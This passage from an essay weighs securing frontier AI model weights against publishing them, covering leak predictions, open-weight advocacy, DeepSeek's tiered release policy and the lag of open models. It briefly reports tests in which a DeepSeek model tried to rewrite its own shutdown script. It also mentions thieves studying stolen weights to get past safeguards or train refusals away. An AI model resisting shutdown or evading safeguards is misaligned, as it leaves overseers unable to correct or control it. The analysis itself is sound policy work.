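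Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs, including in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Seven months later, DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model that way. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek stole the method, and the US agencies accused it of distillation, which guards and vetting would not have prevented. Rivals can evidently catch up a long way without a spy, so tight security would protect a smaller lead than Aschenbrenner expected.

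*Against Aschenbrenner* argues instead that describing AI as a contest between nations helps create that contest. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they put national security first. This is a serious objection to a secret national project, but it has less force against securing the weights, which a company could justify by citing the threat from criminals without mentioning China.

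### The case for publishing the weights

In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are badly placed to stop anyone taking one. Closed models would therefore end up with a few large companies and hostile states, he said, while universities and start-ups went without. He added that giving models away would not undercut Meta's business, because it didn't make its money by selling access to them.

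The argument treats theft and release as more alike than they are. A spy agency that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, whereas publication makes it available to everyone, including criminals who can rent the chips to run it. Even if China were certain to steal a model that could help terrorists, that wouldn't make it safe to publish. Zuckerberg was also describing companies' security in 2024, which they could choose to improve.

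Meta itself has become more selective. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and the research organisation Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API. Muse Spark scored higher on Epoch's overall index of ability than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released the same month, though the margins of error overlapped. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer that September.

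Between those two releases, Meta signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that depending on a handful of them makes each failure worse. They accepted that nobody can control weights after release, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'.

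Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of its July breach with commercial closed models, which refused because of security concerns. The company used open models on its own machines instead. This shows that filters can obstruct a victim during an emergency. But a closed developer could fix much of that by giving verified defenders a version with fewer filters, so the case doesn't by itself justify releasing the weights to everyone.

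Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, called that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

An experiment by Epoch AI supports Papadatos on this point. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which shows that a public fix can help attackers until users receive the update.

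Commercial interests explain some of the support for the letter. Axios noted that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, also signed, but the letter did not commit them to releasing anything.

### Guarding only the dangerous models

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days after the letter's date, it published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, because he feared that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years.

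A research group in Brussels had proposed something similar a year earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argued that developers should publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The researchers acknowledged, however, that no common standard exists. One company can decide that a model is too dangerous to release while another publishes an equally dangerous one after hardly any testing.

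DeepSeek has now put this approach in writing, publishing a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) described the summary in detail. DeepSeek will compare each new model with competing models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will then assign the model to one of three tiers.

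| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | further risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | the committee's approval and written evidence that the remaining risk is well below a red line |

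Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that, under the policy, DeepSeek may still publish a model at L3, the riskiest level, if it finds a sufficient margin of safety, and will hold the model back if it judges the risk unacceptable. DeepSeek may since have taken the policy down, but neither outlet mentions a removal.

DeepSeek also promises to test models without the filters it runs on its own servers, since people who download the weights don't get them. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them.

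Measuring against the strongest open model, as the EU's Code of Practice also does, makes sense for a single release, but the standard rises over time. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at cyberattacks, DeepSeek can publish one slightly less capable under its least strict rules. Each L2 release raises the standard for the next developer in the same way, so a series of individually reasonable decisions could make a very dangerous model public. DeepSeek also relies on its own experts' judgement and has not promised to publish the full analysis for its top tier. The Chinese government might change the rules, since it has not settled how to balance openness with security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

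Selective protection works only if the developer recognises the danger before release. It also suits models better than methods. A company can decide that an old model is harmless and dismiss its leak, as Mistral did with miqu, but a training technique that leaks from a harmless project may be used in somebody else's dangerous model a year later.

### What a thief gains while open models trail

If anyone can soon download a model that is nearly as good, a thief gains only the months until then. Several groups have estimated how many months that is. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with one from the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

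| Source | Date | Ability tested | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | overall | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | overall | 4 months |
| AISI | mid-2026 | cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so these figures don't show a steady trend. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up at cyberattacks. The October estimate is near the top of AISI's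 newer range, perhaps because closed models improved sharply in April.

That estimate also puts GLM-5.3 well behind Claude Mythos 5, though one security commentator had considered them equal. The companies in Project Glasswing therefore probably had more than four months to fix their software.

How the gap is measured also matters. *How far behind are open models* measures how long an open model takes to pass a mark that a closed model has already passed. In one comparison, Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of around 10 months, although the model itself was less far behind than that.

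With a gap of four months, a thief gains four months by stealing a model on its release day, but only one by stealing it three months later. The thief would have to keep stealing newer models to keep a lead.

There are three problems with treating this as the most a theft could gain:

- The estimates mostly compare released models, but a thief inside a company could take one it hasn't released.
- They assume that somebody will go on publishing strong models. If DeepSeek and others start holding their best ones back, a stolen model will stay valuable for longer.
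- The gap may be short partly because security is weak. Amodei says distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, better protection would widen the gap and make theft more rewarding, and it would be circular to cite today's gap as a reason not to bother.

How much a few months' delay matters depends on what people can do in that time. It matters a great deal for software security, because defenders can use the time to find and repair many flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. It matters less for writing essays or answering customers' questions, where an early copy mostly costs the developer some sales. In biology, four months would be too short to prepare a defence that takes years, but even a short delay to an attack is worth having.

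AI research is the hardest case because, if a stolen model could improve its successors, the thief might turn a four-month advantage into a larger one. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work but a lead of a month or two would not. By his figures, an overall lead of four months is uncomfortably close to the bad case.

### What the weights hold that the answers do not

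A rival that can distill a model has less reason to steal it. Amodei thinks distillation alone cannot produce a model equal to the original, but even by his account it brings a competent developer close. Stealing the weights may save such a rival only the last few months of work, plus the computing needed for training.

But a distiller gets only the skills it thought to ask about, while a thief gets all of the model's abilities, including ones that nobody outside the company has noticed. The thief can also study the weights for tricks that get past the model's safeguards, then try them on the developer's service.

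Distillation and weight theft differ most in whether they expose what the developer refuses to sell. If a model contains the knowledge to make a dangerous virus and its filters work, a distiller sees only refusals, which can't teach the skill. Someone who steals the weights gets the knowledge and can train the refusals away. Distillation therefore weakens the case for guarding an ordinary commercial model much more than the case for guarding a dangerous one. This favours selective protection, provided that the filters hold, but the biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for almost a year.

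Ordinary criminals gain less from stolen weights than this might suggest, because they can already download open models that are nearly as good. The main exception is again a stolen model with an ability that no open model has yet.

### What strict security costs

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner used a hypothetical slowdown of 10% and argued that progress at 90% speed is better than having everything stolen. His comparison assumes that strict security prevents all theft and that everything is stolen without it.

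In a less extreme case, security that slowed a developer by 10% would set it back about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out a four-month lead, and the rival otherwise kept its own pace, the slowdown would take three years and four months to set the developer back as much as the theft. If the security only halved the chance of one otherwise certain theft, it would save two months on average, and the slowdown would cancel out that saving in 20 months. The security would be more worthwhile if thefts were repeated, or if the model were dangerous enough that the lead was not the main concern.

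The slowdown might affect safety research most. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, explains that much of this research involves experimenting on the most capable model available. Under strict security, fewer people could use that model, and they would have to wait for approval before running an experiment. They might be unable to export results that revealed too much about the weights, a particular problem for researchers studying a model's inner workings. They could also discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues. The author still considers this "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm.

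Outside researchers would also lose access. AISI says that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires the weights themselves. A closed developer can give selected outsiders access, at some risk of a leak, but the developer then chooses who can check its work.

Secrecy also makes it harder to hold a company or a government to account. Aschenbrenner counts the power to threaten people with prison for leaking secrets as an advantage of a government project. That threat would deter people who help spies, but it would also deter an employee who wanted to tell reporters about a breach the company had kept quiet, as OpenAI did with its 2023 breach.

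If tight security also meant an end to open models, customers would pay more, although low prices help attackers too. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Still, a company can keep its own weights secret without asking others to stop publishing theirs, and Anthropic says this is its position.

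The first company to tighten security bears the competitive penalty. If one developer accepts a 10% slowdown and a competitor one month behind does not, the competitor will catch up in ten months. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, since every company might gain from stricter security if all adopted it, but none wants to go first. A rule that applied to every leading American developer would remove most of the penalty at home. It would not bind developers in China, so American companies would still have to decide how much of their lead to give up to protect the rest.
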